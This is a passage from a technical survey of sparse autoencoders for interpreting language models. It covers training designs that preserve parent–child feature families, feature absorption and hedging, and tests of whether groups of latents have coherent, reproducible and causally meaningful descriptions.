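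They also report that 96 percent of a typical reconstruction, weighted by size, comes from interpretable parts, compared with 29 percent for SAEs. I would not rely on this comparison, because the two figures come from different tests, each covering only 50 activation vectors. For SAEs, a language model judged whether each latent's stored description fitted the context, whereas for the offsets, people judged whether nearby examples shared a concept that distant ones lacked.

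The method builds no lattice, so it avoids the very large number of nodes a lattice can produce, and it needs no threshold on any activation. The number of clouds and the use of ten directions per cloud are arbitrary choices. The largest mixture stores about 352,000 vectors, counting centres and directions. Unlike latents, the method can't place "poodle" fully in both a region for dogs and a region for pets, because an input's memberships must add up to 1.

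In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues tested what the position within a region contributes by intervening on parts of the mixture to change specific information the model was using. They intervened on the regions' centres, with or without the offsets that give the position within a region. For the continent, language or country of an entity, the centres alone worked as well as both together, with accuracies of 86, 64 and 59 percent. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 percent without the offsets.

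## Dictionaries trained to contain feature families

Most grouping methods look for families in a finished SAE. By then, training may already have damaged the relations between latents, most often by stopping a parent from firing on some of its child's inputs. Several research groups have therefore changed the training so that broad and narrow latents can fire together.

### The sparsity cost of a parent and child

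Suppose the animal and canine features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation vector for "wolf" is their sum, (1, 1). An SAE can represent it with two latents, one per feature, each with an activation of 1. It can also use a single latent that points along the sum, with an activation of √2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the merged latent reduces the total activation from 2 to about 1.41, which lowers the training loss of a ReLU SAE by 0.59λ. In a Top-K SAE, it frees a slot for another latent.

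Merging the animal feature into the canine latent has no drawback on other inputs, because canine never occurs without animal, and the animal latent can still fire on "goldfish". Ordinary training thus leads to feature absorption. To keep the parent and child latents firing together, a training method has to increase the loss from merging or reduce the penalty for activating the second latent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

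Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, make merging more expensive. They put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. Each dictionary consists of the first $m$ latents and has to reconstruct the input without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} a_i d_i.$$

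Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. One training step runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes 65,536 scores for each of the 2,048 activation vectors in a batch.
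2. BatchTopK, a variant of Top-K, keeps the largest scores in the whole batch. For an L0 of 40 it keeps 40 × 2,048 = 81,920 of them, so one vector may have 60 active latents and another 20.
3. The decoder starts from its bias and adds the contributions of the first 2,048 latents. The squared distance from the input is the first error.
4. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, which gives the second error, and continues until there are five.
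5. The optimiser adjusts all the weights to reduce the sum of the five errors.

The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while the last 34,816 affect only the fifth. Early latents therefore have to be useful on many inputs, and later ones can specialise.

In a simple example of the effect on absorption, the first Matryoshka dictionary contains only the animal latent, and the second contains both animal and canine. The target for "wolf" is (1, 1), and merging has begun, so animal contributes (0.9, 0) and canine contributes (0.1, 1). The full reconstruction is perfect, so an ordinary SAE's reconstruction loss does not reverse the change, and its sparsity penalty favours further merging. The first Matryoshka dictionary, however, has an error of 0.1² + 1² = 1.01. The derivative of that error with respect to animal's activation is −0.2, so the training step raises the activation. The full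 reconstruction then overshoots along the animal direction, so training reduces canine's contribution in that direction. If animal were inactive on "wolf", the first dictionary's error would be 2, compared with 1 when animal is fully active.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 percent instead of 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

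A Matryoshka SAE has no explicit families, since the order of the latents doesn't show which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. An analyst still has to match them afterwards, but the broad latents are more likely to keep firing on cases that narrow latents also cover. In a small model trained on children's stories, for example, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words that kept firing on "Lily" even though "Lily" also had its own latent. The families may not be stable, because nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity, as Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

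### A small dictionary for each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make the child cheaper instead. They give each latent of a Top-K SAE its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent fires. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in T(x)} \Big( a_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big),$$

where $T(x)$ contains the $k$ top-level latents with the highest scores. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation vector to four or eight numbers, and $U_j$ maps the small SAE's output back to full size. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 sublatents, of which only the strongest fires. A family is a top-level latent with its sublatents, such as a latent for marriage whose sublatents include divorce and engagement.

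A sublatent can't fire without its parent and doesn't compete with it for one of the $k$ slots, so merging the two saves little. The loss includes the full reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone. This second term keeps the parents meaningful, so that they do more than turn their sublatents on and off. Smaller penalties discourage redundant top-level latents and unnecessary activation.

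On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed better and showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents. The comparison favors the hierarchical SAE, which could use 32 parents plus one sublatent for each per input, while the ordinary SAE could use only 32 latents. The results don't show how the hierarchy affects performance at equal sparsity. The hierarchy adds little computation because only the small SAEs of active parents run.

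The architecture also limits each family to two levels and lets at most one of a parent's sublatents fire at a time. If canine and pet were both sublatents of animal, "poodle" could activate only one of them.

### Learning the tree along with the weights

In the design that Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) present in *From Atoms to Trees*, training also decides which latents belong together. They train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each latent can have at most one parent, in the next smaller SAE. The resulting families are trees, and together they form a forest. The loss is

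$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \mathcal{L}_{\ell} + \rho \sum_{p} \Big\lVert a_p d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} a_c d_c \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is the ordinary loss of the SAE at level $\ell$, and $C(p)$ is the set of parent $p$'s children. The second sum covers parents that have children and has a small weight ρ of 0.01. It pushes each parent's contribution to match the total contribution of its children. Training also replaces 5 percent of parent contributions at random with those of their children. Every 5,000 steps, training assigns each latent to the parent one level up with the most similar encoder row, except for the 20 percent with the weakest matches, which get no parent.

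Each level has its own target L0 of 50, so an active parent never counts toward its children's target. Absorption can still occur between a broad latent and a narrow one at the same level. In the largest SAE, absorption was 7.8 percent, compared with 15.6 percent in an ordinary SAE of the same size.

In Muchane and colleagues' design, the canine sublatent adds what distinguishes canines from other animals, but in the forest the canine latent also has to reproduce the animal latent's contribution, because the two contributions should be equal on "wolf". The loss also penalises an animal latent that fires on "goldfish" when none of its children do, so it favours families whose children cover everything the parent does.

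The largest SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained independently, explaining 71.0 percent of the variance compared with 71.2 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, parents fired on an average of 77 percent of their children's inputs, up from 66 percent when Luo and colleagues built a forest from independently trained SAEs. In Qwen3-4B, the figure rose only from 31 to 35 percent. A typical child in that model fires mostly on inputs where its parent doesn't, so a link in the forest doesn't guarantee that the parent fires whenever the child does.

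Parents and children matched almost equally well whether parents were chosen by encoder row, decoder direction or joint firing. These criteria give different results on ordinary SAEs, but here the loss encourages a child to match its parent in both direction and firing. Fixing the forest early in training, instead of letting it keep changing, made the match worse, as did forcing every latent to have a parent.

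Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, impose inclusion directly. They divide one dictionary into layers and set a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is silent:

$$a_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} a_c(x) & \text{if } a_{p(c)}^*(x) > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Silencing the animal latent on "wolf" would therefore also silence the canine latent, so the SAE can't save a slot that way. This rule doesn't apply to latents without a parent. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after the first layer, the first two layers and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

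A child under a parent that rarely fires gets little training and may die. Cao and colleagues periodically move such children to parents with a large accumulated error. If two parents have accumulated errors of 12 and 6, the first gets two of three children and the second gets one, so each parent has an error of 6 per child. The Tree SAE still had many more dead latents than the alternatives. On GPT2-Small, it reconstructed activations better than Top-K and Matryoshka SAEs, and its absorption was about as low as Matryoshka's.

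Guaranteed inclusion doesn't guarantee a sensible family, because a parent can satisfy the rule by firing very weakly. In one Tree SAE, a latent for time expressions such as "today" was weakly active wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Cao and colleagues therefore add a second test for a parent–child pair:

$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big).$$

Here $d_c^*$ is the direction that a linear classifier learns to separate the child's inputs from all others. If that direction for canine is the sum of the animal and canine features, it has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the pair scores 0.71. The time latent scored far lower as a parent of the political latent. More pairs passed this kind of test in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, although some of the learned links still failed.

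### Matching pursuit, without a tree

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how an SAE chooses latents for each input. The encoder picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, then picks the best match for what is left. On a suitable "wolf" vector, it might pick animal first and then canine. Later choices thus depend on earlier ones, but the SAE stores no links between parents and children.

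They tested this on an artificial hierarchy of 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. When sibling directions had little or moderate overlap, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the similarity between siblings, but it did worse on both when the overlap was strong. Even with little overlap, ordinary SAEs merged parents into children, while a Matryoshka SAE kept the hierarchy but distorted the relations between siblings. The matching-pursuit SAE also reconstructed activations from four vision models better than other SAEs at the same sparsity.

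Merging still has an advantage under this selection rule. If the dictionary contains a latent for the sum of animal and canine, its match with the vector (1, 1) is 1.41, compared with 1 for either feature, so the encoder picks the merged latent first and nothing is left to reconstruct. This may be why Cao and colleagues found more absorption and splitting in matching-pursuit SAEs than in ordinary Top-K SAEs on GPT2-Small, despite excellent reconstruction. Costa and colleagues present the design as a way to study hierarchical features and don't claim it is better in general.

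### Feature hedging

Requiring a small dictionary to reconstruct the input causes hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrow dictionaries, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wide ones.

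In one of their examples, a parent feature (say, animal) occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with its child (say, canine) on another 10 percent, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along animal, the average squared error is 0.10, because it misses canine whenever it occurs. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards canine reduces the error to 0.07. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because canine occurs only with animal, so the tilted latent fires no more often.

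Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for the first also includes a negative component of the second. If they tend to occur together but can also occur separately, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing.

A dictionary can introduce a similarity between directions that is absent from the underlying features. The tilted animal latent has a cosine of about 0.29 with the canine direction, although the underlying features are perpendicular. Someone grouping latents by direction could mistake this for evidence that the model represents the two features in similar ways.

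Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new ones represent, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still larger than expected by chance at 65,536.

Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because their innermost dictionary is narrow. Giving the nested dictionaries' reconstruction errors different weights can balance hedging against absorption, but both problems remain. Bussmann and colleagues had tried giving the smaller dictionaries less weight. This improved the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations but increased absorption, so they kept equal weights. They did not measure hedging, so their test can't show which balance is best.

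The same reasoning applies to the first layer of a Tree SAE and the smallest SAE in a feature forest, which also have to reconstruct inputs on their own. This pressure should be weaker on Muchane and colleagues' top level because its separate error has a weight of only 0.1. No measurements of hedging in these three designs are available to confirm this.

### Trees and graphs

Each feature in a tree can have only one parent, so "poodle" cannot belong to both "canine" and "pet". When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents from smaller SAEs to larger ones, they found that some had several plausible parents, and they kept only the best match to make the diagram readable. Zhang and colleagues also found latents with two parents in their lattice study of Gemma-2-2B, and concluded that SAEs need a lattice or graph structure.

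At least one graph-structured SAE existed by September 2026. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) allows each latent to have any number of parents, including none, as long as the links never form a loop. The resulting graph is not a concept lattice, because two latents need not have a unique meet or join.

The method compares whole sets of parents instead of adding links one at a time. All the parents in a set must fire on most of the child's inputs, and their combined contribution must resemble the child's. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. A set must outperform its subsets and other candidates, which removes parents that add nothing. Training then adds a loss that strengthens the chosen relations, and the method rebuilds the graph after each round of changes to the dictionary.

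The graph also helps undo absorption. Suppose a canine latent has absorbed the animal direction, so that it points along (1, 1) and fires at √2 on "wolf" while the animal latent is inactive. The method splits the canine latent's direction into a part along the animal direction and a remainder. The animal latent then has an activation of 1, the canine latent has an activation of 1 along the remainder, and the reconstruction stays the same. One such update on a trained SAE reduced absorption from 42 to 28 percent.

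On artificial data with 24 features, the method recovered every set of parents, including the eight sets with two members. In Gemma-2-2B, about 65 percent of latents had no links. Of those with a parent, 24 percent had more than one, so a tree would lose some of their links. The 24 percent figure depends on the thresholds for accepting a parent.

A latent for people who appeal a court ruling has three parents: a latent for appeals, one for forms of words such as "appellant", and one for parties to a lawsuit. All three parents fire on 442 of the 484 inputs that activate the child, and on only six other inputs. Checking whether all three fire therefore identifies the concept almost as well as the child does, although the child still improves the reconstruction.

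Shen and colleagues also compared the main designs on Gemma-2-2B. A language model used written labels to judge whether links made sense. For the last column, a link also had to hold up on new activations, and the child had to add something beyond its parents.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Absorption | Single-parent links that make sense | All links passing every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
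| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 50 | 66.8% | 51.4% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, graph added afterwards | 50 | 68.0% | 12.7% | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Feature forest | 50 | 66.5% | 10.2% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 41 | 66.3% | 5.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| Graph SAE | 50 | 67.0% | 9.2% | 76.9% | 69.6% |

The differences in reconstruction are small, and Matryoshka's lead over the ordinary SAE is the opposite of what Bussmann and colleagues found. The Tree SAE has the least absorption but also the fewest sensible links, so low absorption is not enough for good families. Cao and colleagues got more favourable results for the Tree SAE, but they used a different model and test.

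The last column favours the graph SAE because two of its checks resemble the criteria used to train that SAE. The judgements of meaning are more independent of those criteria, and on them the graph SAE scores 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary SAE for links to a single parent and 17 points higher for links to several parents (75 percent to 58). An ordinary dictionary searched carefully after training therefore comes close to the graph SAE for single parents, while training the graph into the dictionary helps more when a latent has several parents.

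## Testing whether a group has a single meaning

When Shen and colleagues compared designs for hierarchical SAEs, a language model read the labels of linked latents and judged whether the links made sense. But a label can sound right and still fail to predict which inputs belong to a group. In a stricter test, someone sees only the description and has to pick out which new inputs belong to the group.

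### Describing a group and predicting its members

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on sets of tokens from their Gemma-2-2B study. For each set, they showed Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, 30 tokens from inside the set and 30 from outside it. The model wrote a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b", or answered "no clear pattern". In a separate query, they gave the model only the rule and a held-out sample of tokens, and it selected the tokens that matched the rule. The score was the F1 of this selection.

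The outside tokens resembled the inside ones in length, frequency and whether they were English words. Otherwise, a rule such as "short English words" could score well on almost any set of common tokens.

Researchers first used such tests on single units. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes several versions. In simulation, a language model reads a description and predicts the unit's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In the study of GPT-2 XL that introduced simulation, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. In detection, the model predicts only whether a text activates the unit, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the unit. A high score can be hard to interpret, because it may reflect the predicting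 model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description.

O'Neill and colleagues applied a form of detection to single latents and whole families. For single latents, GPT-4o wrote the labels. GPT-4o-mini was then given six new abstracts, three that activated the latent and three that did not, and rated its confidence that each would activate it. The median correlation between confidence and actual activation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning.

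GPT-4o combined the labels of a family's members into one description, which O'Neill and colleagues call a superfeature. GPT-4o then predicted which abstracts would activate the family. The activating abstracts were strong examples drawn evenly from the child latents.

| Abstracts | Latents | Family F1 | Family correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
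| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

A latent needed a correlation of at least 0.8 to enter a family, but the median family's correlation is below 0.8 in all six SAEs. The shared description therefore loses some of the members' meaning. The F1 scores also look better than they are. If half of the test abstracts activate the family, a description that matches every abstract gets an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). The lowest family F1 scores are only slightly higher.

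A perfect score would not prove that a group has one meaning. The description "dogs or buses" would predict the members of a group containing one latent for dogs and one for buses. A word limit makes long lists harder to write but does not prevent short ones. A useful control would be to describe a random set with the same number of latents in the same way.

### Whether a narrower latent is a kind of the broader one

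A concept lattice places a narrower latent below a broader one regardless of what they represent. Zhang and colleagues tested how often the narrower latent's concept is a kind of the broader one's, as a dog is a kind of animal. They placed 269,580 latents from all 36 of their Gemma SAEs in one lattice and paired each narrower latent with the smallest latent that fires on at least 70 percent of the tokens where the narrower one fires. The two latents in a pair could come from different SAEs.

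The model wrote a rule for each latent in a sample of these pairs. A pair passed if the narrower latent's held-out tokens matched the broader rule and the broader latent's other tokens did not match the narrower rule. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN both lie below a latent for news media. "Reuters" should match a rule about news media, but the names of other news outlets should not match a rule about Reuters. The second condition prevents two descriptions of the same thing from counting as a hierarchy.

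| Share of tokens that activate the broader latent | Pairs | Narrower latent's tokens that match the broader rule | Broader latent's other tokens that match the broader rule | Broader latent's other tokens that match the narrower rule | Pairs that pass | Controls that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 81% | 35% | 22% | 70% | 0% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 54% | 31% | 21% | 32% | 0% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 23% | 17% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

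In the controls, another latent of the same size replaced the broader one. None of these pairs passed, so the breadth of the description alone does not explain the 70 percent pass rate. However, the sample is only 40 pairs, and sampling error alone gives a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 82 percent.

Chance explains much of the difference between the rows. A latent that fires on 40 percent of all tokens will also fire on about 40 percent of any unrelated latent's tokens, so it needs only 1.75 times the chance overlap to reach 70 percent. A latent that fires on 0.5 percent of tokens needs 140 times the chance overlap, which is hard to reach without a real connection.

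Most of the lattice is in the least reliable row, because 87 percent of the narrower latents lie below a latent that fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. Even if the broader latents for the other 13 percent all came from the top row, only about 12 percent of pairs would pass (0.87 × 3 percent + 0.13 × 70 percent). Inclusion alone is therefore a poor guide to meaning, but filtering by size leaves a small, mostly sensible hierarchy that can be built without human labels.

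The top row also has a weakness, because a pair can pass even if the description of the broader latent misses most of the other tokens that activate it. On average, only 35 percent of those tokens matched the latent's own rule.

Single latents have the same problem. The model found a rule for 79 percent of randomly chosen latents, but only 26 percent passed a held-out test, which required a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75. This score averages the share of inside tokens that match the rule and the share of outside tokens that don't, so guessing gives 0.5. In samples matched for size, the pass rate was 22 percent for latents with another latent above them, 22 percent for those with one below them, and 7 percent for those with neither. A latent's position in the lattice therefore indicates little about whether it is easy to describe.

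### What two latents mean together

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether joint regions have describable meanings. They chose 120 pairs of latents that fire together at least five times as often as they would if independent. For 37 pairs, a rule fitted the joint region with an F1 above 0.7. For another six, the model could not describe any pattern, even though some of these pairs fired together 18 times as often as chance predicts. The remaining 77 fell in between.

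A language model also compared each of the 37 well-described regions with its two latents. In 14 cases, it judged the region to be their obvious common meaning. For example, one latent responds to names from the ancient world, such as "Mesopotamia" and "Hadrian", and another to words for outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Both respond to words about ancient times, such as "fossil" and "antiquity". In another 16 cases, the region captured only part of what the latents share.

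The other seven regions had a clear meaning, although the model found nothing in common between the two latents. For example, one latent responds to forms of "add" and its translations, and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting. Their joint region consists of verbs for adding, inserting, attaching, removing and deleting, and its rule scored 0.94. Neither latent's description suggests removing or deleting, though a programmer might see a connection, since adding, sorting and removing are all things one does to a list. Another region contains chemical elements, metals and minerals, with an F1 of 0.78.

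The model also wrote rules for the tokens on which one latent of a pair fires and the other doesn't. These rules had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. They matched the shared tokens, on which both latents fire, more often (34 to 41 percent) than the tokens they were meant to describe (27 percent). For most pairs, the shared tokens seem to include the most typical examples of both latents, while the other tokens seem less typical and have no clear theme.

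A lattice has no nodes for regions where a latent must be inactive. Omitting these regions probably matters little for latents that often fire together.

### How a bad description gets a good score

Asking a language model whether a group makes sense takes less work than testing predictions, but is much less reliable. The model judged that a joint region captured what its two latents share for 38 percent of the well-described regions and 37 percent of the others, so its approval did not help predict whether a description would hold up on new tokens. This also casts doubt on the division of the 37 regions into 14, 16 and 7, which depends on similar judgements.

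Held-out predictions can also mislead, because group members usually make up a much larger share of the test sample than of the full data. Suppose a group contains 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule matches 90 percent of the members and 10 percent of everything else. In a sample with 100 members and 100 other tokens, the rule matches 90 members and 10 others, for an F1 of 0.90. On all 100,000 tokens, it matches 900 members and 9,900 others, and the F1 falls to 0.15.

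The same thing happened with a latent that fires on most tokens starting with b. The model's rule scored 0.93 on the held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary. Balanced samples inflate the scores of broad descriptions in particular, because they contain few of the tokens that such descriptions wrongly include. Language models tend to write descriptions that are too broad, as Feldhus and Kopf note, so the test gives too small a penalty for the mistake they are most likely to make.

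The F1 scores for the 37 joint regions also come from samples of this kind. When Zhang and colleagues collected the tokens that matched each region's rule, an average of only 41 percent were in the region, and the mean F1 was 0.39. The rules thus separate members from a sample of other tokens, but most would not pick out their regions from a whole vocabulary.

A description may not even identify the right part of the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens that matched each rule and looked for the smallest latent that fires on at least 70 percent of them. In 24 of the 37 cases, they found a third, much larger latent. A language model compared 23 of these with the original description and judged 12 to be unrelated. For example, the latent they found for a rule about farming terms was one for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

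Scoring a description on all the available inputs avoids the problem with balanced samples. If that is impractical, researchers can correct the score by weighting each part of the sample according to its true share of the data.

### Random networks and noisy benchmarks

An untrained network can also produce latents with accurate descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input), while others had random embeddings too.

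Heap and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested the descriptions by fuzzing. In the larger models, latents from trained and random networks scored about the same, but in the smallest models, latents from random networks scored lower. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect when there is no pattern at all, but it can't show whether the network learned a pattern or received it from the text.

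Heap and colleagues found that the latents of random networks were simpler, as measured by the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens. A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones, where latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average description scores fail to show the difference between trained and random networks, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones.

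This concern applies to any group of latents that each respond to one word, such as the seven latents for days of the week in GPT2-Small. A good description of each member is weak evidence of learning, and the relation between the members is more informative. Random embeddings give a network no basis for treating "Reuters" and "CNN" alike when each appears on its own, so the kind-of test should be harder for such a network to pass. A network that keeps its trained embeddings is the better control because it could inherit the similarity from them.

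Researchers can also randomize the SAE instead of the network. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random features match trained SAEs on automated descriptions, identifying concepts from a few latents, and causal editing.

Chanin's study audits SAEBench, the benchmark suite that supplied the SAEs for the Gemma tests. Repeating the automated description test on the same SAE with different random seeds gave an average score of 0.839, and differences of less than about 0.016 between two single runs were unreliable. This threshold applies to an SAE's average score, and the score of one small family would probably vary more.

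Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and the description score was not one of them. A small difference between two designs in how well their groups match their descriptions could therefore easily come from the training seed. The audit did not cover SAEBench's measure of feature absorption.

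### Whether a group recurs in another training run

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn different latents. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's estimate that such runs share only about 30 percent of their features. A group can appear in both runs even if its individual latents don't, so the share of groups in common need not be 30 percent.

Suppose one SAE has a single animal latent, and another divides the same activations equally among separate latents for dogs, cats, birds and fish. A matching method that looks for one counterpart finds only partial matches, although the four latents together cover everything the animal latent does. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, developed a method that allows for this. They first give each latent a weight $a_j$, its share of the SAE's total energy,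 where energy is the mean squared activation. They then measure how similarly latent $j$ in one SAE and latent $k$ in the other fire:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}},$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$ and the sums run over all inputs. The similarity is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. In the animal example, it is 0.5 for each of the four narrower latents.

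An optimal transport algorithm then distributes the weight of every latent in one SAE over the latents of the other, keeping the total mismatch low. If $P_{jk}$ is the weight that goes from latent $j$ to latent $k$, the share of group $I$ that ends up in group $J$ is

$$\theta_{I,J} = \frac{\sum_{j \in I,\, k \in J} P_{jk}}{\sum_{j \in I} a_j}.$$

In the idealised animal example, all of the animal latent's weight goes to the four narrower latents, so $\theta$ is 1.

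The measure is not symmetric. In two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99 percent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55 percent of the second's weight, and the rest was matched elsewhere.

Suvorikova and colleagues also compared SAEs for three larger models, including GPT2-Small, and divided the latents into groups by energy. The highest-energy latents, which hold half the total energy, accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the mismatch between runs, while the lowest-energy latents, which hold a tenth, accounted for 28 to 40 percent. Child latents fire less often than their parents and probably have less energy, so a family's parent may recur more reliably than its children. This is an inference, because they grouped latents by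 energy rather than meaning and didn't test whether families recur.

The answer may also depend on how "the same" is defined. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that latents from two SAEs can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. A family could therefore recur under one measure but not the other.

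### Changing a whole group at once

A group with a clear description may still have no effect on what the model does. The Gemma results are counts of overlapping tokens, so they can't show whether Gemma uses any of the groups. Feldhus and Kopf point out that most automated tests of descriptions also measure correlation and do not intervene on the model.

O'Neill and colleagues did intervene on whole families in their search experiment. They used 50 queries from each field, and the search engine returned the ten papers whose embeddings were most similar to the query's. They first changed single latents, setting one that was active on the query to zero and raising an unrelated one to as much as 5. A language model compared the old and new search results and chose, from five options, the topic that had become more or less prominent. Random guessing would be right about 20 percent of the time.

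The alternative was to have a language model reword the query to make the same change. When both methods produced queries with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, changing latents was about 20 percent more accurate. For families, O'Neill and colleagues changed every member, including the parent, by the same amount and used the family's description as the correct option. Accuracy was similar to that for single latents, but changing a family worked better than rewording only when the family was turned down.

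This shows that a family's description can predict the effect of changing the family, but not that the members belong together, because one or two of them could produce most of the effect. Changing each member separately, or changing a random set of latents of the same size, would help distinguish these possibilities. Another limitation is that the experiment changed an embedding after the language model had produced it, so it can't show how the model itself uses the family.

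In an experiment with days of the week, Engels and colleagues changed the answers of the language model Mistral 7B by intervening on a plane found by clustering latents. This is a causal test of a group, although it tests the space the latents span rather than the latents themselves.

Two SAEBench tests remove sets of latents and measure the effect on classifiers trained to detect a concept, not on the model's output. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers keep working. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is a man, and checks whether removing the latents for gender reduces the bias.

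Chanin advises against using either test. With 500 latents removed, scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, the bias test gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones, even with only ten latents removed. These results are evidence against using the tests to measure SAE quality, but not against removing groups of latents in general.

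Families with a parent and children are also difficult to test. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two latents by removing each one's contribution and comparing the changes in output across inputs. If the output depends linearly on the activations, this similarity can't exceed $\rho_{jk}$ in size. Canine and cat never fire together in the eight-word table, so their causal similarity would be zero even if both made the model more likely to write about animals. A fairer test would activate each child separately on the same neutral inputs and check whether the output shifts towards the family's subject each time.

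## Whether human categories reappear as groups

Researchers can also reverse the tests in the previous section by starting from a category that people already use and looking for it in the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues did this for 1,628 categories in their 36 Gemma-2-2B SAEs, including first letters, prefixes, and lists of words such as weekdays. They assigned each category the region of the smallest latent that fires on at least 70 percent of the category's tokens.

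### Letters

In 61 percent of the 936 combinations of an SAE and a letter, the letter's region contains no other whole letter, but the region matches the letter in only 5 percent of combinations. In most of the other cases without a second whole letter, the region holds nearly all of the letter's tokens (a median of 97 percent) but is 2.7 times as large as the letter.

Choosing the smallest latent doesn't explain the mismatch. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the latent with the best F1 for each letter, they got the same latent in 63 percent of cases, and the share of matches was still 5 percent.

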